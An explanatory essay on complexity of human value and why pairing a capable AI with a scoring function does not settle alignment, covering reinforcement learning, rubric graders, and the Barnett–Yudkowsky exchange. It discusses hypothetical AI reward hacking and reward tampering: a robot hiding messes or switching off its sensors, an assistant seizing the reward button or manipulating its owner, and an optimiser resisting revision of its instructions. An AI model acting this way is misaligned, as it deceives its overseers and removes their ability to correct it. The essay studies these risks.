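# The complexity of human value, and why connecting a capable AI to a simple reward function does not make alignment easy

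## How reward is used to train an AI, and the argument in outline

Complexity of value is the thesis that no short rule identifies the outcomes people would, on reflection, call good. Writers on AI safety treat it as one reason to expect trouble with very capable AI systems, since programmers can't give an AI a rule that nobody can write down. A natural reply is that the AI doesn't need to contain the rule. People recognise good work more easily than they define it, so a person, or a model trained on people's judgements, could score what the AI does, and the AI could pursue a high score. The objection is that the score must reach the AI in some physical form, such as a keystroke, a voltage or a number in memory, and an AI that pursues the score may do better by taking control of that signal than by doing good work. Following both arguments requires some knowledge of reinforcement learning,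 the family of training methods in which scores shape behaviour.

### Learning from reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook of the field, distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the correct answer for each example. A reinforcement learner never receives the correct answer. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and has to discover over many trials which actions bring higher rewards. The reward function is the rule or program that calculates the reward from information about what happened.

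Suppose an AI assistant uses a computer to book journeys, answer letters and pay bills for its owner. When the assistant does a job well, the owner presses a button on their desk, which delivers a reward of 1. If the owner doesn't press the button, the reward for that job is 0. The reward channel is the whole physical path that produces and delivers a reward. A channel with a reward button is about the simplest there is, but it still includes the owner's eyes and judgement, a finger, the button, a wire, and the code that writes a 1 into the assistant's memory.

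The formal version, which Sutton and Barto give in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, divides time into steps. At step $t$ the learner receives some representation of the state of its surroundings, $S_t$, and picks an action, $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward, $R_{t+1}$, and finds itself in a new state, $S_{t+1}$. A stretch of experience is therefore a string that begins

$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, A_2, R_3, \dots$$

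A learner in the real world rarely sees the full state, so it has to work from observations, which are the part of the state it can see. The assistant observes an inbox or a page of flights, but not the owner's mood. Its actions are clicks and typed lines. Nearly all its rewards are 0, with an occasional 1 when the owner pressed the reward button.

The learner's policy determines what it does given what it observes. In a language model, the policy is the neural network, which takes the text so far and assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards still to come, $G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$, where $T$ is the last step. Sutton and Barto hypothesise that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a "received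 scalar signal". Much of the later argument depends on the word "received".

A press at the end of a job gives little guidance in the middle of it. Many learners therefore also build up a value function, an estimate of how much future reward a situation or plan will bring. Sutton and Barto show how in their opening chapter, *Introduction*, with a program that learns noughts and crosses. The program keeps a table with one number for each position, its current estimate of the chance of winning from there. Won positions stand at 1, lost and drawn ones at 0, and all others start at 0.5. After each ordinary move (the program makes an occasional random one, to explore, and learns nothing from it) the number for the earlier position shifts a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the number for the later one:

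$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)]$$

The same rule would work for the assistant, with "getting the press" in place of "winning". Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and every journey passes through two situations, "flight booked" and then "itinerary sent", which both start with a value of 0.5. When the owner presses, the value of "itinerary sent" moves a tenth of the way from 0.5 to 1, to reach 0.55. On the next journey, the value of "flight booked" moves a tenth of the way from 0.5 to 0.55, to reach 0.505. Each change is small, but over many journeys the expectation of a press spreads back to the steps that usually precede it. The assistant can then choose between two bookings by their values, without waiting for a press. Sutton and Barto regard this as the ordinary case. The environment gives rewards directly, but the learner has to estimate values from experience, and it uses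 those values to choose.

Credit assignment is the step in learning that determines which thoughts, situations or actions a reward strengthens. It is difficult because the assistant may have taken forty actions before the press, and the press alone does not show which ones mattered. A few did, several did nothing, and one may have been a flattering sentence at the foot of the itinerary. Crude methods spread the credit over everything. Sutton and Barto criticise evolutionary methods for this. These methods try out whole policies and keep the ones that win most often, so after a win, all of the player's behaviour gets credit, including moves that never came up in the game.

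Much current training of language models has gone back to a fairly crude method. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the usual algorithm, trains a second network, the value function, alongside the policy. Its popular successor, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops this second network, which is typically as large as the policy, and so roughly halves the memory and computation needed, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). Instead, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If the assistant drafts a letter four times and the owner rewards only one draft, scoring it 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.25, so that draft is 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it. The method then divides these differences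 by the spread of the group's scores. GRPO usually gives every sentence in a draft the same credit, whether or not the sentence made the draft better.

### Where the reward comes from today

One owner with one button could not supply as many scores as a large language model needs. For some years the main substitute was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to predict which answer people would rate higher. Its prediction serves as the reward. When a program can check the answer to a task, developers now often do without the reward model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as RLHF with a verification function in place of the reward model. The function might compare a solution to a mathematics problem with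 the known result, or run a set of tests on code. *RubricHub* (2026) notes a limitation of the method, which is that many open-ended tasks have no ground truth for a program to check against.

For those tasks the trend is towards AI graders. A developer, or another model, writes a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, count so-called constitutions as the same sort of thing at a more general level: a constitution is a set of written principles that applies to every prompt, while a rubric usually belongs to one prompt or one field. The verdicts still have to become a single number. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, do it with a weighted sum over the criteria,

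$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j V_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $V_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight, negative for things the answer ought to avoid. A rubric for the assistant's journeys might give 5 for the right dates, 3 for a fare within budget and −4 for an invented booking reference. An itinerary with the right dates, an acceptable fare and an invented reference would earn (5 + 3 − 4)/8, or 0.5.

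How good a grader has to be is unclear. Plesner and colleagues trained small language models, of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on medical, legal and financial questions, varying the AI grader that supplied the reward. Three frontier models then marked the results, but they cost too much to use in the training itself. On one set of medical tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $133 per thousand tasks graded, against 45 cents for the open model Gemma 4 26B. Training with Gemma as the grader still achieved, on average, 95% of the improvement achieved with the best grader in the pool. Graders that agreed more closely with the frontier models did not reliably train models better. A Qwen3 8B model graded by another copy of Qwen3 8B ended up worse than it started, even though that grader agreed with the frontier models tolerably well. The average result is encouraging, but the final marks also came from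 AI graders, and Plesner and colleagues do not rule out biases that the two sets of graders share. They describe a perfect grader, an "oracle" that always returns the true verdict, as unattainable.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses rule-based checks and test cases to score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model and has the network being trained grade answers against rubrics. Reinforcement learning also trains the network's grading, so part of the reward channel is now the network that the reward is meant to train. DeepSeek claims that the scores are highly robust and that the method needs few human annotations.

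### Reward function, value function and goal

When people ask what a trained system is "after", they may mean any of three things. One is the reward function, which the designers write. For the assistant, it amounts to "write 1 if the button's circuit closes, otherwise 0", and contains nothing about journeys or the owner. Another is the intended target, the state of the world that the designers meant the reward to stand for. Here that is presumably something like the owner's affairs being in good order, which appears nowhere in the code.

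Some systems learn a value function, which predicts reward and can be wrong. For example, an assistant might keep rating an airline highly because booking it used to earn reward, long after the owner has tired of that airline. A model trained with GRPO has no separate value function, though something that plays the same role may still form inside the network.

The last element is the set of outcomes that the system's behaviour ends up steering towards, including in circumstances that never arose in training. Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand for this and implies nothing about feelings. A utility function describes these wants formally by ranking outcomes by how much the agent wants them, whether or not any reward arrives. After a year of presses, inspecting the reward function would not show whether the assistant wants presses, a contented owner, or neat itineraries for their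 own sake, or whether it has only a loose set of habits that no single ranking describes.

Sutton and Barto deliberately treat the reward an agent is trained on and the goal it learns as the same thing. "The agent always learns to maximize its reward", they write in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. This simplification is reasonable in a textbook about algorithms that do well by that measure, but as a prediction of what goal a particular trained network will pursue, it is a substantive and disputed claim. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant give one reason for caution in *Embedded Agency* (2019). A search through a rich enough space of programs can find a program that itself runs a search, and the goals of the two searches may not be quite the same.

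Sutton and Barto's textbook makes one further simplification by placing the computation of reward outside the agent, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This rule sets a boundary in a mathematical model, but it does not protect an actual button. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, seeing only the screen and touching only the controller, and nothing in the game can act on him directly. Emmy is part of the world she acts on, made of the same material, with no clearly defined input and output channels. The assistant is in Emmy's position because its actions and its reward pass through the same computers, wires and people.

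Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes. It might cover a mess with something it cannot see through, or switch off its vision so that it finds no messes. They call this reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Switching off its vision also interferes with the reward channel itself, a narrower kind of reward hacking called reward tampering. Older writing calls it wireheading, after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes.

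### The argument in six steps

1. Human values have no short description. Any compact rule that someone might write for the assistant ("keep the owner's costs down", "keep the owner smiling") would approve of some outcomes that the owner would hate.
2. A good scoring function might stand in for the description. The owner knows a well-run errand on seeing one, and a well-made judge model might know it too, so let the AI maximise the score.
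3. The score must reach the AI through something physical, whether a button and a wire or a grading program on a server.
4. The AI's experience fits "satisfy the people" and "get the signal" equally well. As long as the owner presses for good work and only for good work, every job that supports the one reading supports the other.
5. A capable AI that wants the signal gains by controlling its source. It can secure more presses, and more reliable ones, by taking over the button or working on the owner than by booking journeys.
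6. So the problem of getting the AI to care about the intended target remains, even with an excellent scoring function to hand.

None of these steps assumes that a capable AI would fail to understand what people value. The question is what the AI would want. The recent form of the reply in step 2 comes from the researcher Matthew Barnett's 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Barnett says at the outset that he is not claiming the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expected AI to fail to understand human values.

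Some critics of step 1 think the description of human values is much shorter than the step's defenders suppose. Others accept that it is long but doubt that its length makes an AI harder to align. The disagreement over step 2 is about how much a scoring function would help. In 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI answered Barnett on this point with the example of a human pressing a button. Few people dispute step 3.

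The most disputed part of the argument is the move from step 4 to step 5. Step 4, if it is right, shows only that the button presses are consistent with two readings. Step 5 assumes an AI that pursues the signal itself, so the argument needs a further reason to think that training would produce one. Critics deny that it would, or at least that it would by default. Others grant the premise but dispute step 5 on practical grounds. They think overseers with good tools can keep control of the channel and judge the work accurately, so trying to seize the button would not be worthwhile for the AI. All of these doubts apply to step 6 as well. That step allows that an AI trained by button might come to care about its owner's affairs, and denies only that the scoring function would by itself ensure this.

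## Why human value is said to have no short description

Writers who defend the first step of the argument use an exact mathematical measure of how short a description can be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million repetitions of "ab" would fill a thick book, but one line of code prints them, so their complexity is low. The first million digits of π look random but also have low complexity, because a short program calculates them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than one that contains the whole record.

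Complexity of value is the claim that any program that takes in a full description of an outcome and puts out a number for how good it is must be long if people are to accept its ratings. *Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, restricts the thesis to an AI that cannot learn from people after its programmers finish it. A short instruction such as "study people and work out what they want" is therefore not a counterexample. Arbital calls such designs "meta". The thesis is that programmers could not write a simple goal directly into an AI, leave it alone, and get acceptable results.

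### Three claims in one

Arbital breaks the thesis into three claims. Intrinsic complexity means that what people value consists of many independent facts, which no simple rule generates. Incompressibility means that attempts to reduce those facts to one simple principle fail. Fragility means that a slightly damaged description can lose nearly all the value. In Arbital's example, an AI receives only 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification of a life well lived. The result might have 0% of the value instead of 95% if the missing bytes required a conscious being to live the life. Someone could accept the other two claims and still reject fragility, because a long description can sometimes tolerate small errors, as a bread recipe does when the baker adds slightly too little salt.

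The evidence for intrinsic complexity is mostly a list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, which the American philosopher William Frankena compiled in his textbook *Ethics*. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, fair distribution, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Arbital argues that one of these values isn't merely a means to another just because the two tend to go together. Free people tend to be happier, for example, but maximising happiness would promote freedom only while the optimiser had few options. An optimiser with little power might give people a bit more freedom, but a very powerful one would do better to build enormous numbers of brains and set each of them to maximum happiness, with no need for freedom.

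Even a single item on the list is hard to define. In an example on Arbital, a programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After more explanation and some labelled examples, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation. The programmer explains that people want their beliefs to be true and their friends to be real, so the AI asks what makes a human relationship good. Each of the programmer's answers adds something that the earlier ones did not imply, and the questions have no obvious end. Arbital compares the task to writing a rule by hand that recognises pictures of cats. The comparison is apt, but it also suggests that an AI might learn values without a handwritten definition, since neural networks learned to recognise cats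 from examples even though nobody had written a good rule.

Arbital also argues that general intelligence would not bring good values with it. Evolution selected human ancestors for answering questions such as where to find fruit and who was plotting against them, yet their descendants worked out general relativity. That was possible because reasoning about facts has a simple core, namely preferring simple hypotheses and revising them on the evidence. If values have no such core, an AI that handles three kinds of moral problem well may fail on the fourth. Arbital says there would be reason to suspect an AI that seemed to produce correct moral answers with no apparent source, since it might only have learned to say what makes programmers trust it.

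### How much the counting argument proves

For incompressibility Arbital offers a piece of arithmetic. A string of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, so there are $2^{8000}$ such strings. To shorten one by 10 bytes, somebody needs a program of at most 990 bytes, or 7,920 bits, that prints it. The number of bit strings of that length or less is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{7920} 2^i = 2^{7921} - 1$$

Each program prints at most one string, so programs of 990 bytes or fewer can print fewer than $2^{7921}$ of the $2^{8000}$ possible 1,000-byte strings. That is less than 1 in $2^{79}$, or roughly 1 in 600 billion trillion. Arbital gives a correct but much weaker bound of fewer than 1 in 1,024.

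The counting argument applies to a string picked at random from all possible strings, but evolution, upbringing and culture produced human values, and the products of orderly processes usually do compress. Photographs and English prose, for example, shrink a good deal under ordinary software. So the argument cannot show that human values resist compression. It supports a presumption against any one clever proposal for a short description, and Arbital more or less concedes this limit, since it says that no central demonstration rules out all such proposals. Arbital otherwise relies on past failures, among them Jeremy Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's reduction of it to the compression of sensory information. Those failures are some evidence that value has no short description, but only weak evidence against reductions that nobody has tried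 yet.

Kolmogorov's measure ignores running time, so human values might, strictly speaking, have a short description. Arbital allows that a small machine, with perhaps 100 internal states, might pick them out by re-running evolutionary histories until one yielded a species much like ours. Some writers also suspect that a few simple innate drives, combined with human experience, are enough to produce human values. Arbital excludes the evolutionary machine because no real computer could run it, and because creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species would be monstrous. That is reasonable, but it changes the thesis. The new claim is that nobody will find a short description of value that they could also trust and run, and theorems about strings can't settle whether that is true.

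### Wishes, smiles and boredom

The best-known illustration of the thesis, Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), uses an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump instead of an AI. The device contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so the user only experiences a future in which it does. The user can also favor better outcomes by giving them a lower chance of a reset.

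Suppose your mother is inside a burning building and you, in a wheelchair, cannot reach her. The device does not understand English, but it has scanners, so you hold up a photograph of her and set the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The device also has a "regret button" to protect you from outcomes you would hate. Its factory settings make any future in which you press the button extremely unlikely, but in the story a burning beam crushes you before you can reach it.

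People who ask someone to rescue their mother from a burning building don't notice how much they leave unsaid, because a human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building to get her out. They want her alive, but also unburned and not terrified. They would reluctantly accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a neighbour. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He grants that a finite description of all such judgements must exist, because the brain is finite, but adds that it need not be small.

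Part of the disaster comes from how the user graded the outcomes. If the user had asked only for a future in which she is outside the building, the device would have returned a fairly ordinary one, and in many such futures a firefighter presumably brings her out alive. Asking for as much distance as possible favours the explosion. The story is therefore better evidence about pursuing a partial description to an extreme than about partial descriptions in general.

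In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay, saying that people had cited it as proof that he and MIRI once expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He called that reading obviously false. The essay is about how complex human values are, which he thinks matters because it determines how much someone has to get into an AI for it to want the right things. The Outcome Pump fits this account, since it understands nothing. Arbital does add that complex values may be hard to learn from labelled examples, because the examples may never include the cases that would settle some of the details, but this concern is also about which values an AI ends up with.

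The distinction between understanding and wanting also settles an older dispute. In his 2001 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to give machines values without writing a description of them. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire the result into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful enough machine with such values might fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied in 2004 that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than any human and would not mistake a molecular picture for a happy person.

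Hibbard was probably right about recognition, but his reply does not answer the objection. A machine can distinguish a smile-shaped molecule from a contented person and still have a goal that does not depend on the difference, if nothing in its training separated the two. A goal that required real human faces would still allow drugs or surgery that fixed a smile on every face. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) cites both Hibbard's article and his reply, and treats the problem as solvable, though not simply. Yudkowsky recommends starting with detailed learning of human values, and inheritance from them.

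Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* considers what could happen if a description of human value were nearly complete. Suppose an AI inherits every human value except boredom. It might look for the best possible experience and then repeat it for everyone forever. Most people would think this a terrible waste, even though each moment would be splendid. Boredom is also harder to describe than it sounds. As Yudkowsky notes in *In Praise of Boredom*, nobody wants to be bored with breathing, which repeats the same motions for decades. A usable rule would have to specify which repetitions matter.

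Critics have replied that any capable agent will acquire something like boredom, because an agent that never tries anything new will not discover better methods. But this kind of boredom gives the agent a reason to explore only while it expects to find something better. Once the agent is confident that it has found the best experience, it has no such reason to stop repeating that experience.

### What a missing value costs

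*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about omissions like the one in the boredom example. It models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose instructions include only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so the robot cannot increase everything at once. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The robot increases a proxy, based only on the attributes in its instructions, as far as these limits allow. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

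Whether that is a disaster depends on the numbers. Take the AI assistant that books journeys, and suppose its owner cares about savings, $x$, and comfort, $y$, both measured from some ordinary level that counts as 0. Let the owner's utility be

$$U = -2^{-x} - 2^{-y}$$

and let the limit on resources be $x + y \le 0$, so that at the limit each extra unit of savings costs one unit of comfort. Utility is always negative in this example, which is harmless, because only comparisons matter. Further gains in something plentiful are worth less and less, while shortages hurt more and more. The owner has been overspending and tells the assistant to maximise savings.

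| Savings | Comfort | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| 5 | −5 | −32.03 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,024.00 |

At first the instruction helps, because the owner was wasting money. Utility rises from −4.25 to −2, the best possible result. By the third row that gain is gone, and each further unit of savings roughly doubles the harm while the proxy keeps improving.

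Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens with every incomplete proxy, given two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This condition would fail if the owner's utility were $x + y$, because a unit saved would always make up for a unit of comfort lost, and the assistant could keep saving forever without making the owner worse off. Second, the lower bound on an omitted attribute must be low enough. If comfort could never fall below −1, the assistant would have to stop at savings of 1, where utility would be −2.5 and the owner would be better off than at the start.

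Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy does no harm, but somebody must then prevent side effects on many things that nobody wrote down. The alternative is to keep revising the proxy. An owner who stopped the assistant at the second row would get the best outcome in the table. They show that regular revision can guarantee improvement, provided that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The person must also remain able to change the instructions, and a robot that maximises the proxy has no incentive of its own to allow that.

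The theorem covers proxies that leave something out. A proxy that includes everything but gives some things the wrong weight can do much less harm. Suppose the assistant's instructions include both savings and comfort but give savings twice the proper weight. The assistant then settles at savings of 0.5 and comfort of −0.5, and the owner's utility is about −2.12, slightly worse than the best possible −2.

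That result does not hold in general. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a final goal with a very large reward, $M$, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. On the way it passes through an instrumental goal, which is useful only because it leads to the final one. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at the instrumental goal, the agent can earn more proxy reward on average by staying there. In the paper's example it collects $M/20$ per step and never moves on. Rewarding the instrumental goal is an easy mistake to make, because it does have value in the sense of a value function, which predicts future reward, and that is easy to confuse with reward itself.

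### Objections to the thesis

Hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, is the clearest example of a simple theory of value. Frankena's list does not refute it, because hedonists can say that freedom and knowledge matter because they bring pleasure, or that people who think otherwise are mistaken. Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) notes that hedonism still has defenders, and tests simple theories of value by imagining an all-powerful "Golem Genie" that enforces one of them literally throughout the universe. Under hedonism, the genie makes endless copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating its most pleasant moment. If the aim is to minimise suffering, it kills everyone painlessly. If the aim is to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people until all they desire is to lie quietly on the ground.

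Most readers recoil from the tiny blissful minds, and Muehlhauser and Helm infer that pleasure is not all people value. A determined hedonist can accept the tiny minds and attribute the recoil to prejudice, but must still define pleasure in terms a machine could use. Muehlhauser and Helm report that some neuroscientists regard pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. A machine with that definition could add the gloss to the sensation of lying still. If pleasure means any reward signal, the machine could build trillions of trivial programs that each hold a large number in memory, and perhaps none of them would feel anything. Hedonism may therefore require a long program even though the theory is short. But if careful reflection would turn most people into hedonists, the list of things they now value greatly overstates the complexity of human value. Arbital admits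 that the thesis cannot be finally established without a worked-out account of what makes moral claims correct.

In her 2019 post *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts mainly questioned the claim that human value is fragile. She pointed out that human faces are also too complicated to describe in a few lines, yet neural networks learn to draw convincing ones. A learned face can be slightly wrong and still look like a face. The standard examples of fragility, in which the programmer forgets consciousness or boredom, are like a description of a face that leaves out the nostrils. People make such errors when they write rules by hand, but a system that learns from many examples may make milder ones. Grace also questioned the assumption that an AI would take over suddenly and keep its first set of values for good. If AI systems gain influence gradually,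 the outcome depends on whether people correct them faster than their influence grows.

The arithmetic of savings and comfort supports Grace's distinction between leaving a value out and getting it slightly wrong. Her comparison with faces is weaker than it looks. A network that draws faces produces typical ones, but when researchers search for the image that a recognition network scores highest, they often find patterns that no person would recognise. An AI that acts much as decent people typically act would be like the network that draws faces, while one that searches all possible futures for the highest score would be like the search for the highest-scoring image.

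The most general argument for fragility also depends on extreme search. A slightly wrong utility function mostly agrees with the right one in familiar situations. A powerful optimiser searches far beyond those situations, where the agreement may break down, and the future that scores best on the wrong function may then be no better than a random one by the standard of the right function. In his 2024 essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that this argument requires only two sets of values that differ a little, so it isn't specific to machines. People's values differ a little, so the argument appears to imply that nearly every other person's ideal future may also be no better than a random one by your standards. The same would apply even to the future you would choose next year, if a book or a love affair changed your values in the meantime.

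Carlsmith has friends who would welcome an endlessly repeated perfect experience, or a life inside a machine that supplies experiences without contact with reality. Yudkowsky uses both futures as examples of total loss. Carlsmith says that nobody has yet defended the hypothesis that people would agree if they thought for long enough, which he calls strong and convenient. *Convergence and Compromise*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, takes a similar view. People with very different outlooks agree today on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but the paper does not treat this as a convincing reason to expect agreement about the best possible future.

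Carlsmith expects that a great many people would produce futures far better than a universe of paperclips. If he is right, the general argument proves too much, and its defenders need to say which differences in values ruin the outcome. Shared biology and upbringing might explain why differences between people are mostly harmless, in which case the comparison gives no reason to expect the same of AI systems. Or the explanation might be something that a trained AI could share, such as some concern for what others want.

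One can accept fragility between people and still take a calmer view of what it means. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* suggests thinking of the value of the future as a product of many factors. Ten factors at 0.9 each give a product of about 0.35, and a single factor at zero makes the whole product zero. Such a future could contain a serious moral mistake even if everyone living in it approved of it. Forethought's *Better Futures* considers it likely that humanity will survive this century, but expects a surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. But a small fraction of an enormous quantity may still be large. In an online *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a contributor to these essays warns against picturing a future at a tiny fraction of the best as barren or hollow. A world could lose "most of the value" in this sense and still give its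 inhabitants every reason to love it, unlike a world of microscopic smiley faces.

A more technical objection is that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, depends on the programming language. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but for a single object, such as human values, it could determine whether the description counts as short. For example, a language with a single symbol for "what people would want on reflection" describes those values in one symbol.

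A defender of the thesis will say that this only moves the complexity into the language, and that somebody still had to put it there. In machine learning, though, training may put it there. The learner's prior, which is the probability it assigns to each hypothesis before seeing the relevant evidence, plays the part of the language. If a hypothesis takes $n$ bits to state in the learner's own terms and has a prior probability of about $2^{-n}$, the learner needs roughly $n$ bits of evidence to settle on it. A yes-or-no judgement supplies at most one bit. A learner that starts from nothing would therefore need at least 8,000 judgements to pin down a 1,000-byte description of value, and in practice many more. One that already has a good model of people might need only enough judgements to single out one of its existing concepts. Large language models may be learners of this sort, since they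 seem to judge everyday moral questions well.

Even if human value had a short description, most of the work of alignment would remain. An unsigned commenter on Arbital's article imagines that all humans are certain they want only as much diamond as possible. The commenter thinks these people would still be in no position to commit irrevocably to a particular specification of what they want. Diamond is easy to describe as carbon atoms that each bond to four others, but a programmer would still have to make an AI care about the atoms themselves, even though everything it had learned about them came through a diamond detector.

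## Giving the AI a function that already scores outcomes

Someone who accepts that human value has no short description may still hope to avoid writing the long one. Suppose a program already existed that could take a description of any outcome and reliably score how good it was. The AI's goal could then be stated in one line, as maximizing that score. All the complexity would be inside the program, so nobody would have to write it into the AI again.

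### Barnett's argument

Barnett made this case in reply to writers at MIRI, who had described a "value identification problem", the problem of distinguishing valuable outcomes from other outcomes for an advanced AI. They gave complexity of value as a main reason to expect it to be hard. Arbital, for instance, attributes the difficulty of building a good AI to the fact that "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse sets a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out everything else Mickey cared about.

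In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett argued that language models had made this part of the problem much easier. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Anyone could describe an outcome to it and ask whether the outcome was good. Barnett concluded that GPT-4 was probably on the way to an adequate solution, meaning one about as good as humans. He claimed that people could now get its judgements in writing and use them as a function, not that GPT-4 cared about human value. He also offered to bet against anyone who thought that AI systems of the near future would be worse than people at telling valuable outcomes from worthless ones.

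Barnett suspects that MIRI's writers missed this possibility because they expected machines to understand language only shortly before surpassing humans at everything, which would be too late to help. Some evidence supports this. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger of MIRI has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee such good language models so early.

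When Yudkowsky added his 2024 note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Barnett restated the argument in a comment. He wrote that if people had a legible function that reliably rated states of the world, they would no longer face the hard problem of getting an AI to care about something complex. They would only have to get it to care about that function, which is simple to refer to however complicated it is inside. For example, "do what scores well with this judge" is a short instruction even if a full account of how the assistant's owner likes to travel might fill a book.

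### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the discussion under the 2023 post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what an AI wants. He argued that nobody has a reliable way to put anything into an AI's preferences, so trying to put in something large and intricate is more dangerous than trying to put in a single bit.

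His 2024 reply applied this to Barnett's function. He wrote that even a perfect black box for evaluating outcomes would not change the complexity of what has to end up inside the AI. It might simplify some approaches to alignment, but they would still fail, because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any particular goal. He added that nobody can connect a function to an AI "directly", since the function has to take some physical form, such as a person with a button.

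Barnett replied that this did not refute his narrower claim. Researchers often call choosing a correct objective "outer alignment" and getting a system to adopt it "inner alignment". Barnett had claimed only that outer alignment looked easier than MIRI had suggested, which could be true even if inner alignment remains hard. He was also more optimistic than Yudkowsky that supervisors could stay in control of the rewards. Yudkowsky rejected the terms, which other people coined years after his essay, and said that questions about this kind of black box don't fit the division anyway.

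Barnett has the stronger argument on the narrow point. If a good scoring function would simplify some approaches, then having one is progress, even if the remaining work is harder. Yudkowsky's claim about what must end up inside the AI is also less obvious than he makes it sound, because a goal can refer to something without containing it. A patient who wants to take whatever her doctor would recommend has a definite goal, even if she knows nothing about medicine. An AI might similarly want whatever the judge would rate highly. But the patient wants the doctor's honest opinion and would not be satisfied with a forged prescription. The AI's goal would likewise have to rule out faked ratings, and a one-line instruction does not ensure that.

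### Knowing, specifying and pursuing

Separating three problems makes the exchange easier to follow. An AI *knows* what people value if it can predict their judgements accurately. People have *specified* what they value if they have something that gives those judgements for any outcome they submit. An AI *pursues* what people value if its behaviour steers towards the outcomes they would judge good. For example, an AI assistant may know that its owner would hate a five a.m. departure, and a judge program may mark such bookings down every time, but the assistant may still book the flight if its goal depends on neither the owner's preference nor the program's score.

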